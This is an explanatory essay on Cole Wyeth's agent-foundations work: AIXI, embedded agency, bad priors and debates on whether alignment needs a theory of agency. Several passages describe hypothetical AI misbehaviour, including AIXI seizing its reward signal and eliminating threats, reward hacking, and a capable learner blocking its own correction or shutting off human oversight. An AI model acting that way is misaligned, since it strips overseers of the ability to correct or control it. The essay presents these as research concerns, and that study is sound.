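# Cole Wyeth on alignment research strategy and the value of agent foundations

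## Who Cole Wyeth is, and why they study an ideal agent

Cole Wyeth is a doctoral researcher in computer science at the University of Waterloo. They study mathematical models of ideal agents and write about which kinds of research could make advanced AI safe. Ming Li supervises their doctorate, and Marcus Hutter advises it. Hutter invented AIXI, the model at the centre of Wyeth's work, and the field around it is called universal AI (UAI). Wyeth also founded and runs AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit. Much of their writing on strategy appears on LessWrong, a forum where people argue about AI risk. The dates of these posts matter because Wyeth changes their mind in public. On their profile there, Wyeth writes that they want the central claims of their academic papers to hold up for ten years. They write posts partly to learn, and the comments often change their view again.

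### The alignment problem and two ways of working on it

The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue what people want, even when it is more capable than the people checking it. A commenter on the July 2026 announcement of AIXI Labs described the current recipe for building such systems as pretraining plus episodic reinforcement learning. A neural network first learns to predict a great deal of text, then practises separate tasks and gets a score for each. The scores shape its behaviour, but nobody writes its goals down, so people can't look up what it will pursue in a situation the training did not cover.

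Prosaic alignment is work on making AI systems built with current machine-learning methods safe, using those same methods. The companies that build the models do much of this work. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how they reason, aimed at AI safety. It developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, whose researchers asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or about calculations too long for it to finish.

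The two camps disagree about how much researchers can learn about future AI systems by studying current ones. Prosaic researchers can run experiments now on the kind of system people use, and can find out that they were wrong. Agent foundations researchers worry that a safety method may pass every such test and then fail on a system that outwits its testers, when the failure is too severe to learn from. They therefore want a theory that already covers the stronger system. Critics usually reply that a theory of agents nobody can build may never describe any system that people do build.

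Wyeth works on the theoretical side of alignment research, but in January 2025 they objected that most approaches to agent foundations build their own mathematical tools and that hardly any advance the theory of AIXI.

### How AIXI works

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), who co-founded MIRI, called AIXI the "perfect rolling sphere" of agent theory. Physics students study perfect spheres before real wheels, and AIXI is a useful idealisation in the same way.

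AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles, as Hutter describes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). In cycle *k*, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent aims to collect as much total reward as possible up to some final cycle *m*. It does not know at the start what kind of environment it is in.

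The agent predicts using the universal distribution, which covers every computer program that could play the part of the environment, reading the agent's actions and printing observations and rewards in return. A program *l* bits long starts with weight 2 to the power of minus *l*, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor. Programs that print something other than what the agent has seen drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) also give a version, equivalent up to a constant factor, in which explanations assign probabilities to what comes next and gain or lose weight according to how well they predicted.

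The agent then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter's formula for the action in cycle *k* is:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-l(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs *q* that would produce a particular history of observations *o* and rewards *r* in response to the actions *a*. The square brackets contain the reward from now until the end. The alternating sums average over whatever the environment might return, and the maxima select the agent's best action at every later step, given what it will have seen by then.

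No computer can run AIXI. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as more a formal definition than an algorithm, because it is only limit-computable. This means a machine could produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but could never determine that they had settled. Wyeth and Hutter note that the exact agent may be even harder to compute, and that limit-computability holds only for an approximation to within a small error.

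### A worked example

Suppose the agent is considering only two explanations, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long, and then observes something that the longer one predicted much better.

| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Starting weight | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Probability it gave the observation | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight × probability | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
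| Share after the observation | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last row is each product divided by their sum, 0.0375. The short explanation began with four times the weight of the long one, but the observation was eight times as likely under the long one, so the long one ends up with twice the weight of the short one.

Suppose the agent must now choose between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 if the short explanation is true, the right lever gives 1 if the long explanation is true, and each gives nothing otherwise. The expected reward is 1/3 for the left lever and 2/3 for the right, so the agent pulls the right one. Before the observation, the expected rewards were 4/5 for the left and 1/5 for the right, so it would have pulled the left. The choice also depends on the size of the reward. If the left lever gave 3, its expected reward would be 1, and the agent would pull it even though it considers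 the short explanation less likely.

With two pulls left, pulling the right lever first reveals which explanation is true, so the second pull is certain to pay. This plan is worth 2/3 + 1 = 5/3, while pulling the right lever twice regardless is worth only 4/3. The formula therefore makes the agent value information without a separate instruction to explore.

### Wyeth's case for starting from AIXI

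Wyeth set out the case in *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*, posted in September 2024. They observed that people in AI safety constantly bring up AIXI, usually to make verbal claims about how it would behave, and that some of those claims are questionable or wrong.

If a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is Bayesian, it holds probabilities over explanations of the world and updates them on evidence. It needs a rich prior, meaning starting probabilities wide enough to cover a complicated world, and it has a utility function, a score for outcomes that it tries to maximize. Wyeth says such an agent requires "at least structural similarity to AIXI". They add that a precise understanding of how to represent the utility function may be necessary for any alignment scheme, because an agent with a badly represented goal will turn to reward hacking, which means getting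 the reward signal in a way its designers did not intend, such as by seizing control of it.

This leads to what Wyeth calls their "central load bearing claim", that studying agents which resemble AIXI is the shortest route to an understanding of real superintelligences. They compare AIXI to the Riemann integral, which mathematicians learn before the more general Lebesgue integral and which nobody would discard without first working out where it fails. They do not say that AIXI is a perfect model of superintelligence.

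The structural argument covers only Bayesian agents. Whether training a neural network produces one is a separate question, as is inner alignment, whether a trained system pursues the goal it was trained on. The central claim is also comparative, so it would fail if some other route were shorter, even if AIXI were a perfectly good model of superintelligence. A commenter made a related argument in 2025 that since nobody can compute AIXI, any real system is at best an approximation, and a theorem about AIXI needs further theorems before it applies to each approximation. Wyeth called this a good point and said their essay should address it.

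AIXI as Hutter defined it maximizes reward. Wyeth expects that, problems of embodiment aside, it would deal with serious threats to itself, take over its reward signal and then eliminate distant threats too, so nobody is proposing to build it in that form. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI mathematically to a wider class of utility functions, which assign a value to each possible history of interaction. This allows for better goals but doesn't specify one. Wyeth had already written, in the discussion of their January 2025 essay, that choosing a utility function aligned with human values is roughly equivalent to the alignment problem itself. In their view, AIXI "modularizes" that problem to some extent by separating the agent's goals from how it learns and plans.

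### The agent outside its own world

The best-known objection to AIXI is that it treats itself as standing outside its world. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game could alter the player. A real AI runs on hardware in the same world it acts on, which makes it what researchers call an embedded agent. AIXI cannot represent itself as an embedded agent because all the explanations it considers are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them contains AIXI.

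This leads to the "anvil problem", in which an agent that gives zero probability to being part of its environment might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. LessWrong's topic page *AIXI* lists critiques along these lines, including Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* and Nate Soares's *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, both from 2014.

Wyeth replied in January 2025 with *Rebuttals for ~all criticisms of AIXI*. They later renamed it *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, called the old title a "drastic overstatement", and granted that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but "insufficiently formal". They accept that AIXI is not embedded in its environment but dispute how much this matters. They point out that people believed for thousands of years that their minds were separate from their bodies, and still mostly avoided falling objects. They add that standard language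 model training doesn't address embeddedness either, yet many people expect agents built on those models to reach general intelligence.

The comparison with people is the weaker half of this argument. Readers had pointed out under an earlier post that people avoid injury largely because it hurts, and that those who feel no pain do maim themselves. Wyeth answered that engineers could fit sensors that lower the reward when the machine is at risk. That would probably work for dangers the engineers foresee, but the engineers would then be supplying the knowledge the agent lacks.

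Their technical answer, from August 2024, is better. Suppose someone interferes with AIXI's hardware so that it outputs bad actions. Under the obvious extension of AIXI to this case, the agent carries on as if someone else had briefly chosen its actions, and learns nothing about its own hardware. Wyeth's variant ignores its record of past actions and recalculates what it would have chosen at each step. If engineers interfere gently before giving it any real power, the recalculated choices don't match the visible results, and the agent has to explain the mismatch as a fact about its environment. A simple explanation is that disturbing this particular machine corrupts its actions. The agent would then expect an anvil dropped on the machine to corrupt its actions permanently, possibly with no reward ever again.

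Wyeth proved part of this. If the interference follows a computable rule, the variant produces any given sequence of observations and rewards with the same probability as ordinary AIXI would in a world whose rules include the interference. The step from that theorem to leaving anvils alone is informal, and Wyeth says it is well justified only for a very good physical approximation of AIXI. They also agreed with a reader that such an agent may find it harder to predict the effects of gaining computing power than of losing it, and left the question open.

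In April 2025 Wyeth and Hutter took the objection more literally and analysed "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. They considered an almost trivial world that returns each action as the reward. If an adversary picks the actions, the agent's predictions can fail to converge on this rule, which a person would spot at once. Rescaling the predictions so that they sum to one, a standard correction, restores learning in every deterministic environment. Neither result establishes how joint AIXI would behave when it chooses its own actions, since it might never produce the adversary's sequence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a later paper on embedded agents, therefore treats joint AIXI as an illustration of how this approach fails and not as a proposed solution.

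Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers built in 2015. It consults an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. This lets the agent consider worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so how it would handle its own improvement remains unclear.

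### Bad priors, and the paradigm Wyeth wants

An older result casts more doubt on AIXI as a neutral ideal. Program length depends on the programming language, which here means the choice of universal Turing machine. For pure prediction, this choice changes the error bounds only by a constant. For AIXI, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky or adversarial choice can make the agent misbehave drastically, such as by repeating one action forever. If the starting weights make every alternative look dangerous, the agent never tries one and never collects the evidence that would correct those weights.

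In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth answers that a prior always encodes some knowledge, and that it is reasonable not to explore when exploring looks too risky. People can still correct the agent's predictions by giving it suitable experience as data. This is a fair defence of AIXI as a model, but it concedes that the agent depends on its prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that the field's standard measure of intelligence is entirely subjective, which makes it difficult to call AIXI the best possible agent without adding that it is best according to a prior somebody chose.

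Wyeth has since partly changed their view on priors. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had argued that the universal distribution could be "malign" because some short programs simulate whole universes, whose inhabitants might try to steer the predictions of anyone using the distribution. Wyeth first judged the argument weak and complained that nobody had proved anything. They later added a note accepting it as plausible, but considered it a needlessly complicated case of bad priors preventing exploration.

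Despite this, Wyeth has continued with the larger project. In the introduction to their LessWrong sequence *AIXI Agent foundations*, they argue that universal AI should be a central paradigm for agent foundations, and that researchers should state AIXI's alleged limitations rigorously within the theory. Wyeth expects that many of the limitations would then prove fixable or would not arise in practice. When a commenter asked where the sequence was heading, they said they wanted to establish AIXI as a standard paradigm for the field, encourage more papers of academic quality and find collaborators. AIXI appeals to them partly because most people in agent foundations already know it at least in passing, which makes it a natural meeting point for a field that Wyeth thinks has split into too many separate approaches. They acknowledge that, as a particularly strong AIXI enthusiast, they are not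 a typical judge.

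## Which gaps in the theory of agents matter for safety

Researchers who agreed to start from AIXI would still have to choose which gaps in the theory to work on. Wyeth discussed that choice in *We are confused about agency*, a February 2026 LessWrong post about a phrase that people in agent foundations often repeat. They usually offer it as a reason to delay AI development until mathematicians have done more work on learning and decision theory. Wyeth labelled the post speculation and wrote it as someone deeply involved in the culture they were criticising.

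### The slogan and the comparison with biology

Wyeth objects to the phrase partly because they think it marks the speaker as a member of the research culture that grew up around MIRI, and does so more reliably than "alignment is hard". The word "confused" is group vocabulary, because LessWrong readers learn to treat noticing their own confusion as a skill.

It is also unclear who "we" are. Wyeth thinks speakers usually mean everyone, but a confident claim about everyone requires serious scholarship. Some professions may already understand agency well, in which case the remedy would be teaching, not research. "We" could also mean agent foundations researchers, or only the speaker. Wyeth finds these last two readings ironic, because the argument often relies on something like the opposite, that the AI companies are too confused to handle superintelligence and "we" are not.

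Wyeth thinks it is an overstatement to say that researchers are confused about agents. They use "confused" to mean a state worse than ignorance, in which a person lacks even the concepts needed to begin. Statistics, economics, game theory, decision theory and learning theory all describe agents and share strong tools such as probability theory. Wyeth doesn't claim to have mastered all of these fields, but thinks one person could, and that existing knowledge very likely covers most of the necessary concepts.

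They go further and say "confused" is the wrong kind of description for the state of knowledge about agency. Agency, in their view, resembles biological life. Living things share principles such as evolution and face common limits from thermodynamics, but they use many different mechanisms, some of them hard to understand. A biologist who hasn't worked out every mechanism is not confused about life. Wyeth is only about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong description.

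tsvibt wrote a long reply to Wyeth's biology comparison, having already worked on a related problem. *Fundamental question: what determines a mind's effects?* (tsvibt, 2023) asks which part of a mind someone would have to set to decide its ultimate effects on the world. In the reply, tsvibt accepted life as perhaps the best available analogy but used it as a counterargument. Biology also had a large literature before Darwin, tsvibt argued, and a biologist in 1900 still lacked fundamental concepts, such as gene regulatory networks (the systems by which genes switch one another on and off), and had no way of knowing they were missing.

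Wyeth called this a potential crux and wondered whether, by the same standard, they would have mistaken Lamarck's partly right account of adaptation for a mature theory. They suspected that the theory of agency today is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, but admitted that they didn't know the history well enough to be sure. tsvibt has the stronger argument here, since a large literature is weak evidence that no major concept is missing. But the two had different standards in mind. Wyeth was claiming that one person could build a picture that explains agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or a little worse. tsvibt called that "kind of a low bar", and both agreed that meeting it would not be enough for alignment.

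### The confusions Wyeth would work on

Wyeth accepts that researchers have many specific confusions about agency, but argues that if the purpose of agent foundations is AI safety, researchers should choose the confusions that seem relevant to safety and name them precisely.

One gap concerns communication and concepts. A powerful learning algorithm that nobody can read is easier to design than one whose knowledge people can inspect, and Wyeth thinks researchers don't yet know exactly what "inspect" would mean here, or whether it is possible. Another gap is corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Decision theory has no settled account of what it means for one system to let another correct it reliably. Wyeth groups both gaps under "understanding trust", a heading they associate with Abram Demski, another agent foundations researcher. Communication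 concerns people's trust in an AI system, and corrigibility concerns the system's trust in people. Wyeth also reports being confused about exactly how the two are connected.

Wyeth doesn't include the definition of an agent among the gaps that matter for safety. A commenter offered about twenty candidates and asked which were agents. Wyeth counted a dog, a steered rocket, Amazon and AIXI, but not evolution by natural selection, and said it was "sometimes useful" to treat the United Kingdom as one. They regard agents as "an empirical cluster" of things that learn and plan, and don't expect AI safety to need a sharp boundary. They granted that some plans, such as giving an AI human values directly, probably would need one, but they mostly dislike those plans.

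Another commenter said that by "confused" they meant unable to design an agent with measurable, useful properties the way a nuclear engineer can design a power plant and predict how it might fail. Wyeth's only objection was that the slogan was an imprecise way to say this.

Wyeth believes that experienced researchers already follow this advice, and that nearly every established agenda Wyeth knows of isolates one confusion that seems relevant to safety. The advice therefore applies mostly to newcomers and to how the field argues in public. Wyeth accepts that following curiosity is useful in day-to-day research, but says that appeals to it often justify "cope", a comforting excuse. They still think some researchers should attack the general confusion about agency more or less directly, and make an exception for Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who in their view do this very well.

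### Whether bounded agents have a clean theory

The first substantial objection in the thread concerned expected utility maximization, the existing theory of agents. AIXI picks its actions by this rule, with reward as the utility. A commenter argued that people who say "we're confused about agency" know this paradigm exists, but mean that its anomalies and limitations suggest a much better one has yet to be found. Physicists before Einstein could also have pointed to many successful equations about space and time, but they would have been wrong to conclude that no deep change was needed.

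Wyeth replied that expected utility maximization works quite well for ideal agents, but said he does not expect a very clean theory of bounded agents, which have limited computing power. Different models may suit different aspects of agency, with some general principles connecting them. On this view, anomalies need not point to a single better theory. The critic conceded that their argument had relied on a clean paradigm for bounded agents, and said they hadn't seen this as the core of the disagreement before.

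Another commenter tried to fill the gap with a correspondence principle. A better theory normally matches the results of the one it replaces wherever the older theory worked, as relativity matches Newton's results at low speeds. The commenter argued that a comprehensive theory of agents with computing limit *b* should therefore become the theory of unbounded agents as *b* goes to infinity, and that one that doesn't is probably wrong. Wyeth answered that this shows only what a clean theory would have to look like, not that one exists.

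Wyeth is right about the logic, as chess shows. A player with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game, assuming that both sides always choose their best move. That rule fits in one sentence, but nobody has a comparably short description of the best chess program that fits on a phone and moves within a second. Programs can approach perfect play as they search deeper, but a programmer can't work out how to write the phone version from that limit alone. The rule is still useful, because many chess programs are built around a cut-down version of the same search. Wyeth hopes AIXI can play roughly the same role in the study of real agents.

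The principle also rules out few theories. Suppose one theory predicts that an agent with computing limit *b* succeeds with probability 1 − 1/*b*, and another predicts 1 − 100/*b*. Both probabilities approach 1 as *b* grows, but at *b* = 200 they are 99.5% and 50%. Richard Ngo, who proposes to understand agents as coalitions of cooperating smaller agents, made a similar point in a separate discussion with Wyeth. Ngo thinks coalitions and AIXI-like agents converge in the limit of perfect planning, but the coalition picture will describe realistic agents much better, including agents well beyond human ability.

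The commenter later explained that they had meant the principle as an illustration of why they find a better theory likely, not as a proof. Wyeth and the commenter are therefore left with different expectations, and Wyeth had given reasons for their own in earlier work. One guiding question of *Meta-theory of rationality*, the sequence that includes the February post, is how elegant the algorithms for intelligence should be. In *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?*, an earlier post in the sequence, Wyeth says that a useful theory should not depend on arbitrary details of its definitions. The Turing machine passes this test, because changing the number of symbols on its tape does not change which functions it can compute.

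The lack of a theory of the best agent to build physically does not seem to matter for safety. Wyeth discusses a version of such a theory by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which an agent is a string of bits on a machine's tape and the best agent is the string that earns the most reward. The best string probably depends on the machine, just as the best program for one computer may not run on another. Wyeth doubts that even a superintelligence would derive many important theorems at this level.

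These reasons are evidence against a universal recipe for the best bounded agent, but weaker evidence against general laws that bounded agents obey. tsvibt agreed with Wyeth that elegant and complete theories of bounded rationality are unlikely, but still expected a much deeper understanding to be possible. A laptop's operating system must handle a keyboard, a screen and a network card, so no short formula captures it. People can still understand it far better than the raw machine code, because its designers built it in layers on good algorithmic ideas. If bounded agents are similar, a theory of them could be long and untidy and still remove much of the confusion.

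The best precedent for optimists is computer science. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that theorists used reasoning alone to work out much of what computers can do, and that agents can be understood the same way. A commenter there objected that computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal version, and that people remember the successes of pure reasoning and forget its many failures. Another replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that reasoning from first principles also produced information theory and much of Einstein's and Galileo's work. These examples show that pure reasoning can succeed, but they don't help much in estimating the odds for agency, since nobody in the exchange had a count of the failures.

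Wyeth has also moved towards the critics on Bayesianism. In the discussion with Ngo, they wrote that they were increasingly convinced that it is not a complete theory of intelligence, and that it may not be the best foundation for agent foundations research. Bayesian learning works best when the truth is among the explanations the agent considers. AIXI meets this condition in any computable world because it considers every program. An agent with a time limit apparently can't consider every predictor that fits within the limit, because running them all would take longer than the limit. Wyeth still endorses Bayesian methods where researchers can write down a reasonable set of explanations that contains the truth, and they remained unconvinced by coalitions. But their admission makes the paradigm's trouble with bounded agents look more like the anomaly the critic had in mind.

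### Engineering or science

Wyeth's second answer to the comparison with Einstein was that AI safety is "fundamentally an engineering problem". Like the moon landing, it has a specific goal, and people usually reach such goals by tackling the obstacles directly rather than by following curiosity towards a new paradigm. Wyeth added that even Einstein began from a specific problem, the fact that observers in steady motion all measure the same speed of light.

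The commenter who had raised the correspondence principle disputed both halves of this. In their view, the passages on synchronising clocks in Einstein's 1905 paper are hard to tell apart from a philosopher's reasoning about time. And an engineering problem, they argued, is one where people already understand the relevant principles and are only trading cost against safety. On the moon-landing scale, they put AI safety at about the stage of the Tsiolkovsky rocket equation:

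$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

The equation gives the speed a rocket gains, Δ*v*, from the speed of its exhaust, *v*ₑ, and its mass before and after burning fuel, *m*₀ and *m*₁. Tsiolkovsky published it in 1903, 66 years before anyone stood on the moon.

Wyeth replied that engineering problems can contain scientific ones, and that they had never meant a "mere" engineering problem. Wyeth calls safety an engineering problem because people want a result from it, and understanding is a means to that result. The commenter agreed with Wyeth on the facts but thought it misleading to call the science a subproblem when it is far larger than the engineering.

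The remaining difference is one of emphasis, but it affects which work people choose. The rocket equation supports Wyeth's position more than the commenter may have intended. It showed anyone who wanted to reach space that the ratio of fuel to rocket was a main obstacle, and so which problems to solve next. Wyeth wants agent foundations researchers to work this way, and *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?* had already asked them to be able to explain how their theories could eventually be useful. But this method depends on knowing what the goal requires. Rocket engineers could say what counted as a landing, while Wyeth admits that nobody can yet say precisely what it means for a system to be corrigible.

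### Whether one safe mind requires a theory of all minds

Wyeth's other long exchange was with tsvibt, who argues in a 2023 essay that it is "out of order" to design a mind with chosen effects before understanding what determines the effects of minds in general. An obvious candidate for what determines them is a part that an outsider can easily adjust to steer the whole mind, which tsvibt (2023) calls a "rudder" in *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*. A utility function is the rudder of a classical agent, so AIXI has one by construction. tsvibt does not assume that every mind has one, and allows in the earlier essay that there may be no small set of parts that determines what a mind ultimately does.

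Wyeth responded to that admission by doubting that the question has a clean general answer, just as there is none for what determines the course of an ecosystem or a developing embryo. tsvibt agreed that there may be no fully general answer but rejected the comparisons, arguing that ecosystems and embryos are fairly easy to knock off course and don't correct themselves, while a mind can largely aim itself.

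Wyeth then argued that designers don't need the general answer. No method can check whether an arbitrary program does what it should, but programmers can write particular programs that they can prove work. Similarly, people might design one predictable mind without being able to predict every possible mind. tsvibt conceded that the sentence is wrong as Wyeth read it, and that designers may not need to understand most minds. tsvibt said that, in context, the essay was working through the tension between needing only one mind that works and having to understand minds somewhat more generally to build it. tsvibt didn't know how much more generally.

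The analogy with programs has a limit that tsvibt had identified in the original essay. If people control every detail of a mind, it has no creativity and is nearly useless. A useful mind would have to grow mostly under its own power, and its designers would have to know what determines its effects after it has grown. A proof that a learning program follows its learning rule may not show what it will learn. Wyeth partly grants this, noting that even agents with a sound theoretical basis tend to become opaque as they run. They treat this opacity as a communication problem, and say that safety requires clearing up confusion about one specific agent more than about agency in general. They also suspect that people could build a self-improving AI with very little theory.

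By this point Wyeth had agreed that researchers lack the concepts they need to align AI, and proposed "We are confused about AI alignment" as a narrower and more useful slogan. tsvibt thought this conceded too much, because it suggests that researchers understand how agents relate to their goals as long as nobody tries to change the goals. tsvibt estimated, using admittedly made-up numbers, that half of alignment belongs to the core theory of agency. Wyeth thought it was a strategic mistake to aim for the core of what a mind is when the goal is to understand, for example, the core of what trust is.

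The rejoinder in the thread under *We are confused about agency* was that a mind that can rewrite itself will keep some of its parts and discard others. Researchers who don't understand minds well can't tell which parts will last, so they may build their safety method on one that the mind later removes. tsvibt therefore counts whatever stays stable when a mind changes itself as core theory. In tsvibt's human example, a person can decide never to torture anyone pointlessly and keep to that through any other change they choose to make.

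This objection is strongest against Wyeth's plan for corrigibility. A system that accepts correction is of little use if it later modifies itself to stop accepting it, so a theory of corrigibility has to cover at least some of what survives self-modification. The objection is weaker against work on communication, because people who could read a system's thoughts could check them again after each change, as long as the thoughts stayed readable.

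## What makes alignment hard, and how current methods measure up

Wyeth conceded in February 2026 that researchers lack the concepts they need to align AI. In May, in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, Wyeth tried to identify what makes the problem so hard. RL is reinforcement learning, or training by scores. Wyeth begins by complaining that most of the technical safety work they read makes no progress on the hard part of alignment. Wyeth thinks many researchers feel this way but agree less on what the hard part is.

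Their own answer is that every approach runs into the same obstacle, which they call the "hard core". They set aside politics, competition between companies and incompetence, which make the situation worse but don't explain what blocks a technical solution. Wyeth admits it would be surprising if such different approaches all failed for one reason, but thinks the "expansive graveyard of failed proposals" suggests a common culprit. That inference is weak by itself, since there would also be many failures if each proposal had its own fault. One commenter replied that there are several core problems. The claim therefore depends on whether Wyeth can find the same obstacle in each method.

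### Why copying a mind solves only the easier problem

Wyeth first defines solving alignment as giving a machine the same preferences as its human "principal", the person it should serve, even though the machine is smarter. Mind uploading would achieve this. A scanner with no intelligence of its own would record someone's brain in fine detail, and a computer would run the recording as a simulation. The simulated person would want what the original wants. The computer would make the copy smarter than the original by letting it pause the world and think before it acts.

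This definition doesn't require the principal to be a good person, and it allows the copy's values to drift later, as people's values do. Wyeth admits a gap for indexical preferences, which depend on who holds them. If Ana wants to win a chess tournament, her copy may want to win it itself. Uploading works fully only for people without such preferences, which gives Wyeth another reason to prefer uploading altruists.

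Nobody can yet scan a brain in this way, and Wyeth thinks the technology is at least decades behind AI. They therefore also define a harder problem, the "full" alignment problem, which is to build an intelligent machine that "quickly learns to share the preferences of a human" without damaging those preferences as it learns. Persuading the user to want something easier would presumably count as damage.

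Uploading doesn't solve the full problem because people do the difficult parts in advance. They point the scanner at the right person and write the code that runs a brain. In the full problem, the machine has to learn most of this itself. A machine that could invent a brain scanner and pick out its user would have to be highly intelligent before it had copied anyone, and until then it would be acting on other preferences.

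### Uploading with more steps

Wyeth had already proposed a way to copy a person without a full brain scan in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, posted in September 2025. A program would learn to imitate one person by predicting what they do and gradually become a working copy of them. Wyeth is confident that a typical copy would care at least a little about its original, and believes that some people's copies could be almost perfectly aligned with them.

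Wyeth also suspects that an AI would have to be a copy of a person to be aligned with them. To serve someone well across very varied tasks, an AI has to predict what that person would want in each, and Wyeth expects its model of the person to grow into a full emulation. Wyeth has no proof of this, and accepts that a truly selfless altruist, whose values barely refer to themselves, may be a counterexample.

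Yudkowsky raised the main objection, warning that an alien actress must be smarter than a person to predict what that person will do. Suppose someone thinks of a four-digit number. A simulation of their brain produces such a number in a single run, but training scores the imitator on the probability it gave to the number the person chose. If that probability is about 1 in 10,000, the simulation would have to run tens of thousands of times to estimate it. Training may therefore favour something cleverer than a simulation, such as a superhuman planner that is good at guessing what people do but need not behave like them in new situations.

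Wyeth calls the argument sound but thinks there is a way around it. If the person's next action is certain, one run of the simulation gives both the action and its probability, and the cleverer predictor has no advantage. Wyeth would therefore give the imitator recordings from the person's brain, which make the next action much easier to predict. Since the imitator might then read off a decision the person has already made, engineers would supply older and older recordings as training went on.

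These two measures conflict. A recording from a second ago may be enough to tell which word someone will type next, but one from yesterday isn't, and the added uncertainty gives the smarter predictor an advantage again. Wyeth replies that engineers only have to make the problem easy enough. They would also train the imitator from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model, so that it probably wouldn't start out much smarter than the person.

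In a later note, Wyeth considers the biggest obstacle to be ensuring that the imitator never needs to predict the world outside the person. If someone's next move depends on a phone call, a good imitator has to model the caller too. Preventing this would take a very carefully designed training environment, and Wyeth isn't sure how difficult that would be. Copies would also almost certainly gain less from extra computing power than ordinary AI systems do. Unless people paused the more dangerous kinds of AI development, the copies would have to learn to improve themselves safely, which Wyeth thinks is very hard.

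Several commenters worried more about the people involved than about the engineering. One pointed out that a flawless copy of a ruthless person would still be dangerous, and another that people could abuse copies on private servers without anyone noticing. Wyeth replied to the first that society would copy many people, who could band together and enforce norms as people do now. This works only if the copies have roughly equal power, which the second commenter doubted.

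### The argument in five steps

The May 2026 argument explains why a machine that has to learn its principal's preferences is dangerous while it is learning them:

1. Nobody can write down the relation a machine should have to its principal. There is no formula for a particular person, and shortcuts go wrong. If the principal is whoever has access to a certain terminal, the machine can seize the terminal and become its own principal.
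2. The machine therefore has to learn the relation, just as image classifiers learn to recognize cats without a mathematical definition of a cat. But learning is fragile. A cat detector that learned from indoor phone photos probably won't work on a drone.
3. Learning this relation takes interaction and competence. One photo is enough to show a cat, but people want different things in different circumstances, and no snapshot reveals them all. The machine has to try things and observe the results, which takes skill to do well.
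4. A competent learner can interfere with its own correction. Engineers normally release a system, see what goes wrong and fix it, which works because people are more capable than the system. A superintelligent system would increasingly decide for itself what happens after a failure.
5. Small errors in training can therefore become unrecoverable, because the system with the error can also prevent the repair.

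Wyeth supports the last step with results from reinforcement learning theory. In some environments, an agent that explores enough to guarantee the best long-run behaviour has to make catastrophic mistakes. Pain and disgust usually keep people out of such traps. Developers will select AI systems for similar instincts that keep the systems running and useful. But losing the ability to correct an AI is a trap only for people, so those instincts won't stop the AI from disabling that ability.

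The argument depends most on its third step, that learning takes competence. The danger arises only if the machine can resist correction before it has learned to care about its principal. Wyeth says this may happen for a time, because competence has to come before alignment. This is his reply to the common objection that a machine smart enough to fight its overseers would also be smart enough to know what they want.

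This step could fail if learning to care takes much less competence than defeating human oversight. A new assistant can learn an employer's habits in a few weeks without being able to take over the firm. If the gap is as wide for AI, developers could finish teaching a machine to care while they can still correct it. Wyeth's wording allows for this. They say only that competence "may be a prerequisite" for learning to care, and they expect it to be one if the relation turns out to be complex.

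Language models are a reason to think the gap could be wide. One commenter noted that these models already speak human languages, in which a phrase can pick out a person far more compactly than a formula can. Constitutional AI, which trains models to follow written principles, relies on this. Someone replied that the idea was useful but warned that reinforcement learning makes a model's language drift towards whatever earns reward. So the disagreement is partly about how much reinforcement learning a model can undergo before "my user" stops meaning what people mean by it, which researchers can test.

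Wyeth also considers whether full alignment is possible. People care about each other's preferences at least a little, so perhaps a machine could care a lot, although evolution did not select very strongly for this in humans. A commenter replied that evolution reliably produces total caring when the incentives are right. Spawning salmon die for their offspring, and ants and bees die for their mothers and sisters. Kin selection explains this, because an animal that helps enough close relatives passes on its genes through them.

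The reply is good evidence that very strong caring can exist, but it is less useful for training a machine. Evolution worked over many generations and could discard its failures, whereas Wyeth worries about a learner that stops people from discarding it. Also, a bee can die for the hive without learning what a particular sister would want in an unfamiliar situation.

### Assistance games and legibility

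Assistance games are the best-known attempt to specify the relation mathematically. The machine's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to infer from what the person does. But if it assumes that people are rational, it will infer from a smoker's failure to quit that the smoker wants to smoke. Wyeth says the method works only if the machine reliably treats the right human as its principal, and only if that human is either perfectly rational or irrational in ways that someone can fully specify. Wyeth thinks this "sounds doomed". They are also wary of computational superimitation, which Vanessa Kosoy works on, because very few people understand its assumptions well enough to question them.

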